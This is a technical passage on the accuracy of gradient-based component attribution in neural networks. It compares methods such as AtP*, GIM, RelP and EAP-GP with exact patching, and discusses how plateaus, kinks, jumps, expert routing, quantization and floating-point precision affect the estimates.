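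AtP\* also comes with a way to bound the effects of components it missed:

1. Set aside the K components with the highest scores.
2. Patch many random subsets of the remaining components.
3. For each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that do not.
4. Find the smallest threshold for which a statistical test rules out a larger effect for every remaining component, at the chosen confidence level.

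In one experiment with K = 1,024, this procedure located the largest missed component fairly early. In another, no large effect remained, and the bound kept tightening as the number of subsets grew.

The bound assumes that the effects of patching components together roughly add up. If each subset includes each component with probability p, pairwise interactions bias a component's estimate by p times their sum. For example, if p = 0.01 and the interactions sum to 3, the bias is 0.03. Smaller subsets reduce this bias but require more runs.

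The softmax correction applies only to queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax. A neuron several layers earlier can act through the same saturated head, but its gradient still passes through the flat part of the softmax. In Zhang and Wang's later comparison, their version of AtP\* reduced typical errors only modestly. Several methods from 2025 instead change the whole backward pass, or the points where it starts.

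### GIM: estimating joint effects

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) addresses a different kind of zero gradient. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe an attention head that divides its attention between two tokens with similar value vectors. If one token's score falls, softmax shifts the weight to the other and the output barely changes, an effect they call attention self-repair.

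The gradient with respect to the score of token j is

sⱼ Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ), summed over all k ≠ j

where s is the attention weight and g is the metric's gradient with respect to that weight. Suppose the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the values of g are 1, 1 and 0. The gradient for the first token is 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098. Removing that token entirely lowers the metric by only 0.019, so the gradient is right that the effect is small. Removing both large tokens lowers the metric by 0.98. The gradient fails only if the researcher wants to know the joint effect.

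GIM aims to estimate the joint effect with three changes to the backward pass:

- **A flatter softmax.** GIM recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2, which makes them more even. In the example, the product of the first and third weights rises from 0.0098 to 0.042.
- **Frozen normalization.** GIM treats the rescaling factor as a constant.
- **Halved gradients at multiplications.** When a query and a key both depend on the same input, the gradient counts the input's contribution twice. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input of 3 that the network multiplies by 4 for the query and by 5 for the key. The product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting the input to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient predicts 360, and halving it gives the right answer.

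On a benchmark that scores circuits by how much of the model's performance they recover, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that hurt performance. GIM and EAP-IG were about equal on the benchmark's other measure, how closely circuits match the full model. Since that measure ignores signs, Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing positive contributions from negative ones.

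The benchmark also includes exact patching of individual connections for three model-task combinations. GIM scored higher than exact patching on two (2.02 against 1.21, and 2.47 against 0.85) and slightly lower on the third (2.24 against 2.30). Exact patching has no approximation error, so a method can score higher on this benchmark without estimating individual patching effects more accurately.

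The flatter softmax also contributed less than the other changes when Edin and colleagues removed each in turn. They used GIM to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, then scored GIM by how far the prediction fell without those words. For Gemma-2-2B on yes-or-no questions, the score dropped from 0.59 to 0.53 without the flatter softmax, to 0.37 without frozen normalization and to 0.09 without the halving. In some other cases, removing the flatter softmax improved the results.

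### RelP: replacing tangents with proportions

Relevance Patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs layer by layer. RelP freezes the normalization factor and treats each activation function as multiplication by a constant. For example, it holds Φ(x) fixed in GeLU, which equals x times Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When MLP layers multiply two activations together, RelP halves the coefficients.

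Holding Φ(x) fixed replaces the tangent with a straight line through the current point and the origin. For a neuron whose input falls from 2 to 0, RelP predicts the exact change in output, −1.954, while the tangent predicts −2.170. But for a neuron whose input rises from −3 to 2, the actual change is 1.958, while RelP predicts 0.007 and the tangent −0.060. RelP can therefore miss a neuron that a patch switches on.

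Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patches on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table gives correlations for four of their eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
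| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

The improvements for MLP outputs are very large in the GPT-2 models. A few badly estimated components can sharply lower a correlation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues single out the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, where Nanda had also found attribution patching unreliable.

RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. The experiments used no special rule for attention, so the gradient through a saturated softmax is still near zero. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP used far less computation than integrated gradients with ten steps and found circuits that were about as faithful.

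### EAP-GP: choosing a path that avoids flat regions

EAP-GP changes the points at which EAP-IG takes its gradients. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one connection on the IOI task and found gradients near zero over the first and last fifths of EAP-IG's straight path. They argue that these saturated stretches make the scores unreliable, and propose a path that bends around them. At each of five steps, the method moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the network's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt.

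A weakness of this argument is that a flat stretch contributes little to an integral because the metric changes little there. In the attention example, the average of five evenly spaced midpoint gradients was within 1% of the actual effect despite the flat start. Averaging the slope only over the steep stretch from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9 would give −1.90, about twice the actual effect.

The EAP-GP score multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the two original activations, whereas a standard path integral multiplies each gradient by the step taken there. Every step also has a length of exactly 1, and the update rule doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted activation. The completeness property of integrated gradients therefore does not carry over.

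The circuits can still be good. The table gives results for IOI in GPT-2 Small, with circuits that keep 2.5% of the connections.

| Method | Behavior recovered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s |

This is the largest gain that Zhang and colleagues highlight. With 1% of the connections, EAP-IG did slightly better, 42.5% against 41.1%. In GPT-2 XL, the difference on IOI was less than 3 percentage points at every circuit size. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, two of their tables show opposite rankings of the methods at the same circuit size.

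### What the methods lose by replacing the derivative

The argument for these replacements is that a rule giving the exact effect of removing an entire contribution can be more useful than one that is exact only for an infinitesimal change. A researcher looking for a circuit may also care more about which components matter jointly than about the effect of replacing each one alone.

The objection is that Taylor's formula no longer limits the error. In the example of the halved gradient, suppose the input falls from 3 to 2.9 instead of to zero. The product then falls by 11.8, whereas the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 12 and the halved one predicts 6. As the change gets smaller, the ordinary gradient becomes more accurate, but the halved one still predicts only about half of the actual change.

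Without convergence for small patches, the earlier error bounds don't apply, and agreement with the true slope at small steps is not a valid test. Only comparison with exact patches can show whether the scores are accurate. GIM did poorly on important heads in Zhang and Wang's comparison, so its scores may be unreliable as estimates of individual effects.

The softmax correction in AtP\* doesn't have this problem. It computes the softmax exactly and uses a first-order Taylor approximation only for the rest of the network. If that part is smooth, the error still shrinks with the square of the change in attention weights.

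### Plateaus around real activations

The flat stretches so far come from single operations, but whole language models can also respond weakly to small shifts in the residual stream. Researchers call the regions where this happens activation plateaus or stable regions. The S-shaped curves that Janiak and colleagues measured between unrelated prompts show such plateaus. Their curves for randomly initialized models were nearly straight, so the plateaus develop during training. When they replaced the residual stream after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the jump in the curve was smoother but still clear.

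Saturation in a few units is unlikely to explain these plateaus. Along the path between two dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the output typically jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign. Checking the units one by one would therefore not show where a plateau ends.

The path of the perturbation also matters, because a straight line between two activations of equal length passes through shorter vectors. If the two are perpendicular, the midpoint is 29% shorter than either end. To separate direction from length, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the activation at an early layer, the second by default, and measured the response at the second-to-last layer. They chose distant layers because plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie in between.

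*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that real activations withstand perturbation better than random vectors of the same length. One interpretation is that later layers correct small errors. If so, the slope at a real activation partly measures how well the network suppresses disturbances, and gives little information about the effect of replacing that activation with another valid one.

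Plateaus make step size harder to choose. A small step gives the slope of the plateau, which may be barely larger than the noise. In the attention example, if the metric has a noise level of 0.0001, a central difference needs a step of about 0.07 to reduce the standard error to 10% of the slope, and the truncation error is already 8% at that step. A larger step may cross the edge of the plateau, and the estimate then depends mostly on where the edge is.

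Estimating the sensitivity requires a step inside the plateau and enough precision to measure a small slope. For the patching effect, the full patch is the right step. Intermediate steps help find the plateau's edge, which can be done on a sample of components before choosing a step for the rest.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) used a simple version of this measurement in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They moved activations toward a random activation and recorded the step at which the distance from the unperturbed run, measured at layer 11, first exceeded 20, a threshold specific to their setup. For a component score, a natural alternative is the fraction of the patch at which half of the effect has appeared. This fraction is 0.68 in the attention example and 0.5 in the running example. A value far above 0.5 suggests that a gradient at the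 starting point will underestimate the effect.

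## Kinks, thresholds and discrete choices

The plateaus described above end in steep but smooth stretches, whereas some response curves have kinks or jumps. At a kink, the curve is continuous but its slope changes abruptly, as when a ReLU switches on. At a jump, the value itself changes abruptly, as when a network switches from one internal module to another. Taylor's formula does not hold across a kink or a jump, so the error estimates and corrections based on it do not apply there.

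### Finite differences across a break

The function ReLU(t − 0.03) is flat until t = 0.03, then rises with a slope of 1. Its true slope at t = 0 is zero, as is that of a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0.03.

| Step h | Forward difference, kink | Forward difference, jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Extrapolated from 0.1 and 0.05 | 0.1 | 30 |

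Suppose a kink at distance c raises the slope by J, and the curve is otherwise straight. A step h longer than c goes past the kink by h − c, so the forward difference is

D₊(h) = f′(0) + J(1 − c/h)

Richardson extrapolation removes an error term proportional to h, but this error contains 1/h and no positive powers of h. If both steps pass the kink, the extrapolated error is J(1 − 3c/h). The extrapolated value of 0.1 in the table is close to the truth only because h is close to 3c. Steps of 0.07 and 0.035 would give an extrapolated value of −0.29, although the curve never falls.

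For a jump of size S and a step of size h, the error is S/h. It doubles each time the step halves, until the step no longer reaches the jump and the error drops to zero. Extrapolation gives three times the error of the larger step.

The order-of-convergence check detects both problems. When all three steps extend past the break, the ratio is 0.5 instead of 2. If the estimates themselves roughly double each time the step size is halved, the break is probably a jump.

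A kink exactly at t = 0 is harder to notice. For ReLU(t), the central difference is 0.5 at every step size, which is half the jump in slope, and extrapolation also gives 0.5. The estimates agree perfectly, but the slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. A better test is the gap between the forward and backward differences:

[f(h) + f(−h) − 2f(0)] / h

For this ReLU, the gap is 1 at every step size. On a smooth curve, such as the running example, it shrinks in proportion to h, from 0.127 at h = 0.1 to 0.064 at h = 0.05.

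Breaks do not affect a direct measurement of the patching effect, but they do affect predictions of it. In *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects*, Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025) explain that nearly every function in deep learning belongs to a well-behaved family that mathematicians call tame. A tame response curve has finitely many smooth pieces, so for a curve with finite jumps

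f(1) − f(0) = ∫₀¹ f′(t) dt + the sum of the jumps

Integrated gradients (IG) estimates only the integral of the gradient. For the kinked curve, ten midpoint gradients give 1.00, close to the true effect of 0.97. For the curve with the jump, any number of gradients gives 0, although the true effect is 1. A kink still slows convergence. On a smooth curve, the quadrature error shrinks as 1/K² with K intervals, but with a kink it can be as large as J/(2K), where J is the change in gradient at the kink.

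### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

ReLU has no derivative at zero, so software has to assign one. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all use 0. This convention can give a wrong result even when the whole function is smooth. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives the example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere. Its derivative at zero is 1, but the software returns 0.

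Mathematicians often describe a kink by its Clarke subdifferential, the set of all values between the nearby slopes. For ReLU at zero, this is every number from 0 to 1. The chain rule does not carry over exactly to these sets, and *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yu. E. Nesterov's work, notes that combining arbitrary members of them can give an incorrect answer. *MASLA* (2025) describes a weaker guarantee. If software uses a fixed, valid choice for each basic operation, the result is still a generalized gradient, though it may lie outside the Clarke subdifferential. The guarantee does not cover arbitrary custom backward rules or programs that branch.

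Lee and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks in which every unit has its own bias, a trainable constant added to its input. Automatic differentiation with respect to the weights then gives the correct derivative wherever one exists, and a member of the Clarke subdifferential elsewhere. The result does not directly apply to component scores, which use derivatives with respect to activations. If both biases in the example are zero, the function of x is still a straight line, and the software still returns a derivative of 0 at x = 0.

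In exact arithmetic, a unit's input would almost never be exactly zero, but rounding makes zeros more common. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) computed gradients for 1,000 random sets of weights in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They did this twice, with the derivative at zero set to 0 and then to 1.

| Precision | Weight sets with any difference | Batches with a difference | Median relative difference in those batches |
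|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% | 0.05% | 117 |
| 32-bit | 40% | 0.0002% | 25 |
| 64-bit | 0% | 0% | – |

The convention therefore rarely matters, but when it does, the difference can be many times the size of the gradient. Wider and deeper networks had more affected weight sets at 16 and 32 bits. In a separate training experiment in 32-bit precision, two runs with the same starting weights and data stayed identical for 64 steps, then diverged at step 65, when the input to one ReLU was exactly zero.

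Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, has the same problem when two values tie. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) distinguishes points where the software's derivative is wrong even in exact arithmetic from points where it is wrong only in floating-point arithmetic.

For component scores, exact zeros most likely come from the researcher's choice of baseline. If a ReLU layer has no biases and IG starts from an all-zero input to that layer, every unit starts at its kink, and the software returns a zero gradient through the whole layer. Midpoint gradients avoid this because they are not evaluated at the endpoint.

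### Curvature that second derivatives miss

A network built only from linear layers and ReLUs has a response curve made of straight pieces if the metric is also linear, as a logit difference is. Its second derivative is zero except at the kinks, where it does not exist. The second-order correction of Zhang and Wang is therefore zero, however strongly the curve bends overall. Their reliability score also fails. For the curve 0.1t + ReLU(t − 0.03), the score is 0, which indicates a reliable estimate, but attribution patching predicts an effect of 0.1 and the patching effect is 1.07. A transformer with ReLUs still has curvature from its softmax and normalization layers, so the correction is not zero, but it leaves out the contribution of the kinks.

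Finite differences can pick up that contribution if the step is long enough. Suppose ten kinks lie at t = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, and each raises the slope by 0.1. The slope climbs from 0 to 1 and the patching effect is 0.5, the same as for the smooth curve t²/2. The gradient and the Hessian at t = 0 are both zero, so the second-order estimate misses the entire effect. Forward differences at steps of 0.4 and 0.2 are 0.2 and 0.1, and extrapolation gives the correct initial slope of 0 because many small, evenly spaced kinks act like ordinary curvature. More generally, if kinks occur at random with density ρ and each raises the slope by J, the average error of a forward difference is ρJh/2, which is proportional to h.

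Sirignano, Sadhwani and Giesecke (2015), in *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk*, used finite differences for this reason. They trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers on records of 120 million US mortgages and wanted to know which variables interact. Their measure compares the effect of shifting two variables together with the effects of shifting each alone, and they note that it works for piecewise-linear functions. For early repayment, the strongest interaction was between the original interest rate and the state's unemployment rate.

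For example, in ReLU(x + y − 1.5), moving either x or y alone from 0 to 1 has no effect, but moving both raises the output by 0.5, so the interaction is 0.5. With shifts of 0.1 instead of 1, the measured interaction would be zero. Interaction scores of this kind depend on the size of the shifts, so researchers should report that size with the score. Dividing by the square of the shift, as one would to estimate a second derivative, can make this dependence worse. For max(x, y) at a tie, equal shifts of Δ give an interaction of −Δ, so the quotient is −1/Δ, which grows in magnitude without limit as the shifts shrink.

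### Selection in sparse autoencoders

Some sparse autoencoders introduce jumps of their own. A TopK autoencoder gives every feature a score, keeps the k largest positive scores as coefficients and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2 and scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, the coefficients are 5, 3 and 0. If the third score rises by 0.2, they become 5, 0 and 3.1, so a small change in one score moves two coefficients by about 3 each. The gradient before the change does not capture this jump, because the derivative with respect to an unselected feature's score is zero. JumpReLU autoencoders give each feature a fixed threshold, and the coefficient jumps from zero to roughly the threshold when the score rises past it.

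*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often such jumps occur. Using five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for small Pythia models, Li set one feature to zero and observed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected. The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients.

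An attribution graph, which predicts these effects from gradients, normally keeps the original selection. Li's margin graph uses the same gradients but adds the predicted change to every feature's score, then applies the TopK rule again. The name refers to a feature's margin, which is how far its score must move before the selection changes. The table gives median errors after setting one feature to zero, relative to the size of the actual change. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

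| Autoencoders | Original selection | Selecting again |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M, layers 6–7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The last two rows, which use the same model and layers, show that kinks do much less harm than jumps. With the ReLU autoencoders, 69% of interventions moved some feature across zero, but those features accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

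Better gradients help only when the features are also selected again. On autoencoders that Li trained himself, averaging gradients along the path and then reselecting reduced the error from 0.017 to 0.000009, pooled over several intervention strengths. The margin graph was less successful when many features changed at once. Its error was 0.670 when all 16 selected features in Pythia-70M were removed, compared with 0.631 for the original selection.

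The margin graph is also slower than measuring the effects directly. For 48 interventions at one token position on an A100 GPU, it took 10.3 milliseconds, while rerunning the layer took 2.9.

More accurate coefficients did not produce better predictions of the model's output. On subject–verb agreement, Li inserted the predicted coefficients into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. The mean error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the original selection and 0.237 for predicting no change. Li held fixed the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Normally, when a feature enters or leaves the selection, that part changes in the opposite direction and cancels much of the jump.

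The jumps therefore come largely from the autoencoder, while the model's own activation changes more smoothly. A researcher who wants to know which features switch on should repeat the selection. For measuring effects on the output, keeping the original selection worked better in the test, but the test covered only one task and one pair of autoencoders.

### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, the jumps occur in the model itself. Each routed layer contains many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. When two experts swap places at the cutoff, their router scores are equal, so they usually receive the same weight. If that weight is 0.2 and the experts add 3 and 1 to the metric per unit of weight, the swap changes the metric by 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4.

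In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well derivatives predict the effect of replacing experts. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses eight of 256 experts per routed layer, and Gemma4-26B-A4B-it, which uses eight of 128. At the last token, they replaced one expert in each of up to three layers and measured the change in a logit difference. The table gives the average error of five second-order steps on 24 questions.

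| Later layers | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose experts freely | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Keep their original experts | 0.000249 | 0.001385 |

Nearly all of the error came from changes in expert selection. Adding steps barely reduced it, as the formula for a curve with jumps predicts. On a subset of the interventions, going from five steps to 20 reduced the error from 0.05692 to 0.05691 on Qwen and from 0.115 to 0.113 on Gemma.

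Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found the same problem with IG on OLMoE-1B-7B. When the model recomputed its expert routing at each point on the path, the attributions fell far short of completeness. Holding the routing fixed substantially reduced the gap. Nguyen ran the model in BF16 and evaluated gradients at interval endpoints, so some of the remaining gap may be rounding and quadrature error.

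Freezing the routing makes derivatives accurate but changes the quantity being estimated. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) deliberately freezes it, removing one expert's contribution without letting the router pick a replacement and without rescaling the other weights. This measures the expert's contribution as the model used it, rather than the effect of running the model without that expert. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, freezing later choices kept 91% to 93% of the average size of the effects. An average can hide larger differences in individual effects, so this does not make the two quantities interchangeable.

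To predict effects with free routing, Xu and colleagues estimate the contribution of later swaps separately:

1. Compute the usual second-order estimate.
2. Record the router scores and the outputs of both selected and unselected candidate experts in the original run.
3. Predict how the intervention changes later router scores, apply the selection rule again, and estimate the effect on the metric.
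4. Repeat the third step with the later selections fixed.
5. Add the difference between the two results to the second-order estimate.

Across 158 questions, this reduced the error of the five-step method by 60% to 63% on Qwen and by 22% to 47% on Gemma. It also found more of the expert combinations with the largest effects. On Qwen, the share of the true top five that it found rose from 63% to 79%. The method currently takes more computation than running the edited model. The main results use FP32, and earlier measurements in BF16 showed smaller gains.

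A researcher can also avoid the jump by measuring the router's scores instead of the final output. *RouterInterp* (2026) defines an expert's routing margin as the gap between its router score and the score it must exceed to be selected. The margin usually varies continuously with the activation, so a gradient can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers it.

### Quantized and spiking networks

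Quantization stores numbers on a coarse grid to save memory and time. *Singularity-aware Optimization via Randomized Geometric Probing* (2026) lists it among the causes of step discontinuities in modern networks. Its effect on component scores depends on what the researcher perturbs. If only the weights are quantized, they stay constant during an activation patch, and the response curve is as smooth as it would be without quantization. Quantizing the activations, or rounding the weights again after perturbing them, turns the curve into a step function.

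Finite differences then have the same rounding problem as in BF16, but on a coarser grid. Rounding shifts each value by at most half the grid spacing q, which adds an error of at most q/h to a finite difference with step h. The step therefore needs to span many grid cells.

Gradients need a different remedy because the true derivative of a step function is zero almost everywhere. The straight-through estimator treats rounding as the identity function during the backward pass, which gives it a slope of 1. Standard software already does the same for floating-point formats such as BF16, in which activations also move in steps, though much smaller ones than in quantized networks.

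In a spiking network, a neuron sends a signal of 1 when its internal potential crosses a threshold and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually train these networks with surrogate gradients, which replace the derivative of the step with that of a smooth curve. The score then depends on the width of that curve. Suppose the potential is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and a patch raises the potential by 0.2. The neuron fires, so the effect on its output is 1. With the surrogate σ((v − 1)/w), where v is the potential and w the width, the predictions are:

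| Width w | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.02 | 0.07 |

A surrogate gradient can give training a useful direction even if the size of the component scores computed from it isn't meaningful. As with the modified gradients of GIM and RelP, the only way to check the accuracy of scores from surrogate gradients or the straight-through estimator is to compare them with exact patches. A limited search found no such comparison for either method in language models.

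### Accuracy and sampled tokens

A smooth network's response curve can still jump if the metric is discrete. Accuracy on one prompt is either 0 or 1 and changes only when two logits cross. Its gradient is zero on almost every prompt, so averaging gradients over a dataset also gives zero.

Finite differences of accuracy work on average but are noisy. If a full patch raises the correct answer's logit lead by 0.5 on each of 1,000 prompts, and 10% of the prompts fall within each one-unit range of the lead near zero, the slope of accuracy at t = 0 is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A step of 0.1 flips about five prompts, and if the flips are independent, the standard error of the slope estimate is about 0.022. At a step of 0.01, the expected number of flips is 0.5 and the standard error rises to 0.07, which is larger than the slope. The logit lead is the natural replacement because it has an ordinary gradient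 on every prompt. A researcher who cares about accuracy can predict the new leads and count how many change sign, much as Li's method reapplies the selection rule.

Sampled tokens behave in a similar way. Suppose the running example is the probability of "Paris", and a researcher estimates its slope by sampling 1,000 tokens before and after a step of 0.1. The standard error is about 0.16 with independent random numbers and 0.07 with the same random numbers in both runs. However, each sampled result is still a step function of t when the seed is fixed, so the condition for extrapolation fails. Reading the probability from the softmax output removes the sampling error. For longer generated text, this only works if the researcher fixes the text and measures its probability, which is again a different target.

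### Smoothing with random perturbations

A curve with breaks has a well-defined slope once it is averaged over nearby values of t. The central difference is the exact slope at t = 0 of the curve's moving average over a window from t − h to t + h. At a break, it therefore gives the correct slope of the averaged curve, but the researcher still has to judge whether the window is narrow enough for their purpose.

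Random smoothing replaces the fixed window with noise. If Z is a standard normal random number and s is the noise width, the smoothed curve is the average of f(t + sZ), and its slope at t = 0 is

E[f(sZ) · Z] / s

where E denotes the average over many draws. The formula uses only outputs of the network, so f does not need a derivative. The table applies it to the two curves from the beginning of the section, whose true slope is zero.

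| Noise width s | Smoothed slope, kink | Smoothed slope, jump | Standard error for the jump, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 3.81 | 0.59 |
| 0.03 | 0.16 | 8.07 | 1.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.44 | 1.21 |

With narrower noise, the estimate describes a smaller region around the original activation but is less precise, because the formula divides by the noise width, s. At a width of 0.01, only about one draw in 700 crosses the jump, so most sets of 100 draws would give an estimate of exactly zero. Using each draw with both signs, as in a central difference, reduces the estimate's variance. Perturbing many components at once increases it, because each component's estimate then includes the random effects of all the others.

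Averaging gradients at randomly perturbed points gives the same smoothed slope for the kink as averaging outputs does. For the jump, it gives zero because every individual gradient is zero, so only averaging outputs captures the effect of a jump.

Extrapolating to zero noise does not reliably recover the original slope either. Bach extrapolates successfully over a smoothing parameter λ, but to locate the minimum of a function with sharp corners. Under his assumptions, the error in that location is proportional to λ, plus smaller terms. The slope near a kink has no such expansion. Combining the smoothed slopes at widths of 0.1 and 0.05 with central-difference weights gives 0.24 for the kink and 7.6 for the jump, when both should be zero.

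The width is therefore part of the score's definition, and a researcher has to choose it on other grounds. One reasonable choice is how much the component normally varies between similar prompts. Repeating the estimate at half and double that width shows whether the ranking of components depends on it.

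## Perturbing weights and training examples

Changing a weight affects every input and every token position, whereas patching an activation affects only one run of the network. Researchers therefore usually measure how changing a weight affects the loss L(θ), the network's average error over many examples, where θ is the vector of all its weights. Taylor's formula applies as before, and it extends to training examples because removing one changes the weights that training produces.

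### Scores for removing a weight

Setting the weight wᵢ to zero is a patch of −wᵢ in one coordinate. To second order, the change in loss is

−gᵢwᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight and Hᵢᵢ is the corresponding diagonal entry of the Hessian.

In 1990, LeCun, Denker and Solla used this formula for pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting weights. Their method, Optimal Brain Damage, assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. This leaves a score of ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ² for each weight, and the method deletes the weights with the lowest scores.

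Later Taylor pruning scores often use the first-order term, gᵢwᵢ, instead, because it needs only an ordinary gradient. At an exact minimum, this term averages to zero over the training data for every weight, so these methods take its absolute value or square on each batch before averaging. The result measures how sensitive the loss on individual batches is to the weight, rather than the change in average loss.

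Optimal Brain Damage also ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which describe how weights interact. Suppose the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and both weights are 1. Removing either weight raises the loss by 0.5, which equals its score. Removing both raises the loss by 2, but their scores add up to only 1. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) notes that methods using the full Hessian were infeasible beyond small models, so pruning methods usually keep only interactions within a block or layer.

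### Why removal is a large step

Removing a weight changes it by 100% of its value. A simple case is a single weight w = 4 with the loss ln(1 + e⁻ʷ), the logistic loss on one example.

| Change in the weight | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | 0.036 | 0.071 | 0.109 |
| 4 to 0 | 0.072 | 0.213 | 0.675 |

The second-order estimate is 34% too low when the weight is halved and 68% too low when it is removed. The loss is nearly flat at the starting point, like the response curve of a saturated attention head.

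Each training step changes a weight far less than removing it does. AdamW, a common optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, removing a weight of 0.02 changes it as much as about 2,000 steps in the same direction.

The accuracy of pruning scores depends on which weights a researcher removes. Deleting a random 10% of the weights moves the weight vector θ by about 32% of its length. If the weights follow a normal distribution, deleting the smallest 10% moves it by only 2.3%. A score can therefore be accurate for the small weights that pruning usually removes but inaccurate for the large ones that an interpretability researcher may care about.

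### Gradients that fail even for small steps

Rounding error can make a weight gradient useless at any step size. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) tests this on Gemma-4 by moving a set of weights in the lowest block against the gradient and dividing the actual change in loss by the predicted change. An accurate gradient gives a ratio close to 1 for small steps.

With gradients computed in BF16, the ratio was 0.10 or less on four of five prompts for steps from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. It was often negative, which means a step meant to lower the loss raised it. The loss was in FP32, so rounding in the loss is an unlikely explanation.

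Higher precision does not necessarily solve the problem. For prompts with images, adding noise with a relative size of 10⁻⁷ changed the FP32 gradient so much that the gradients with and without noise, each summed over five prompts, had a cosine similarity of only 0.53. FP32 rounding errors are about as large as this noise, so the FP32 gradient may be unreliable too. Higher precision should help for text prompts, where three times as much noise left the FP32 gradient unchanged and its cosine similarity with the BF16 gradient was only 0.29.

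Averaging over more prompts also helped little, because gradients from different prompts were almost perpendicular and their sum grew no faster than the noise. A researcher can repeat this test with a few small steps and an FP32 loss before using weight gradients as scores.

### Hessian-vector products from two gradients

Second-order estimates for many weights need HVPs, which automatic differentiation can compute exactly, as it does for activations. The alternative is a central difference of gradients:

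Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + hv) − ∇L(θ − hv)] / 2h

Here v is the direction of interest, scaled to length 1. Granziol and Juarev use this method for models whose weights are spread over many GPUs:

1. Each GPU adds hv to its own share of the weights, and the system computes the gradient over the data.
2. Each GPU subtracts 2hv from its share, and the system computes the gradient again.
3. Each GPU subtracts the second gradient from the first, divides by 2h and restores the original weights.

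Ordinary training code can run all of these steps, but a standard exact HVP often must gather the full set of weights, which takes a lot of memory and communication. The difference in computation is smaller. By the count in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), two gradients take six matrix multiplications per linear layer, and an exact HVP also takes a constant multiple of the work for one gradient.

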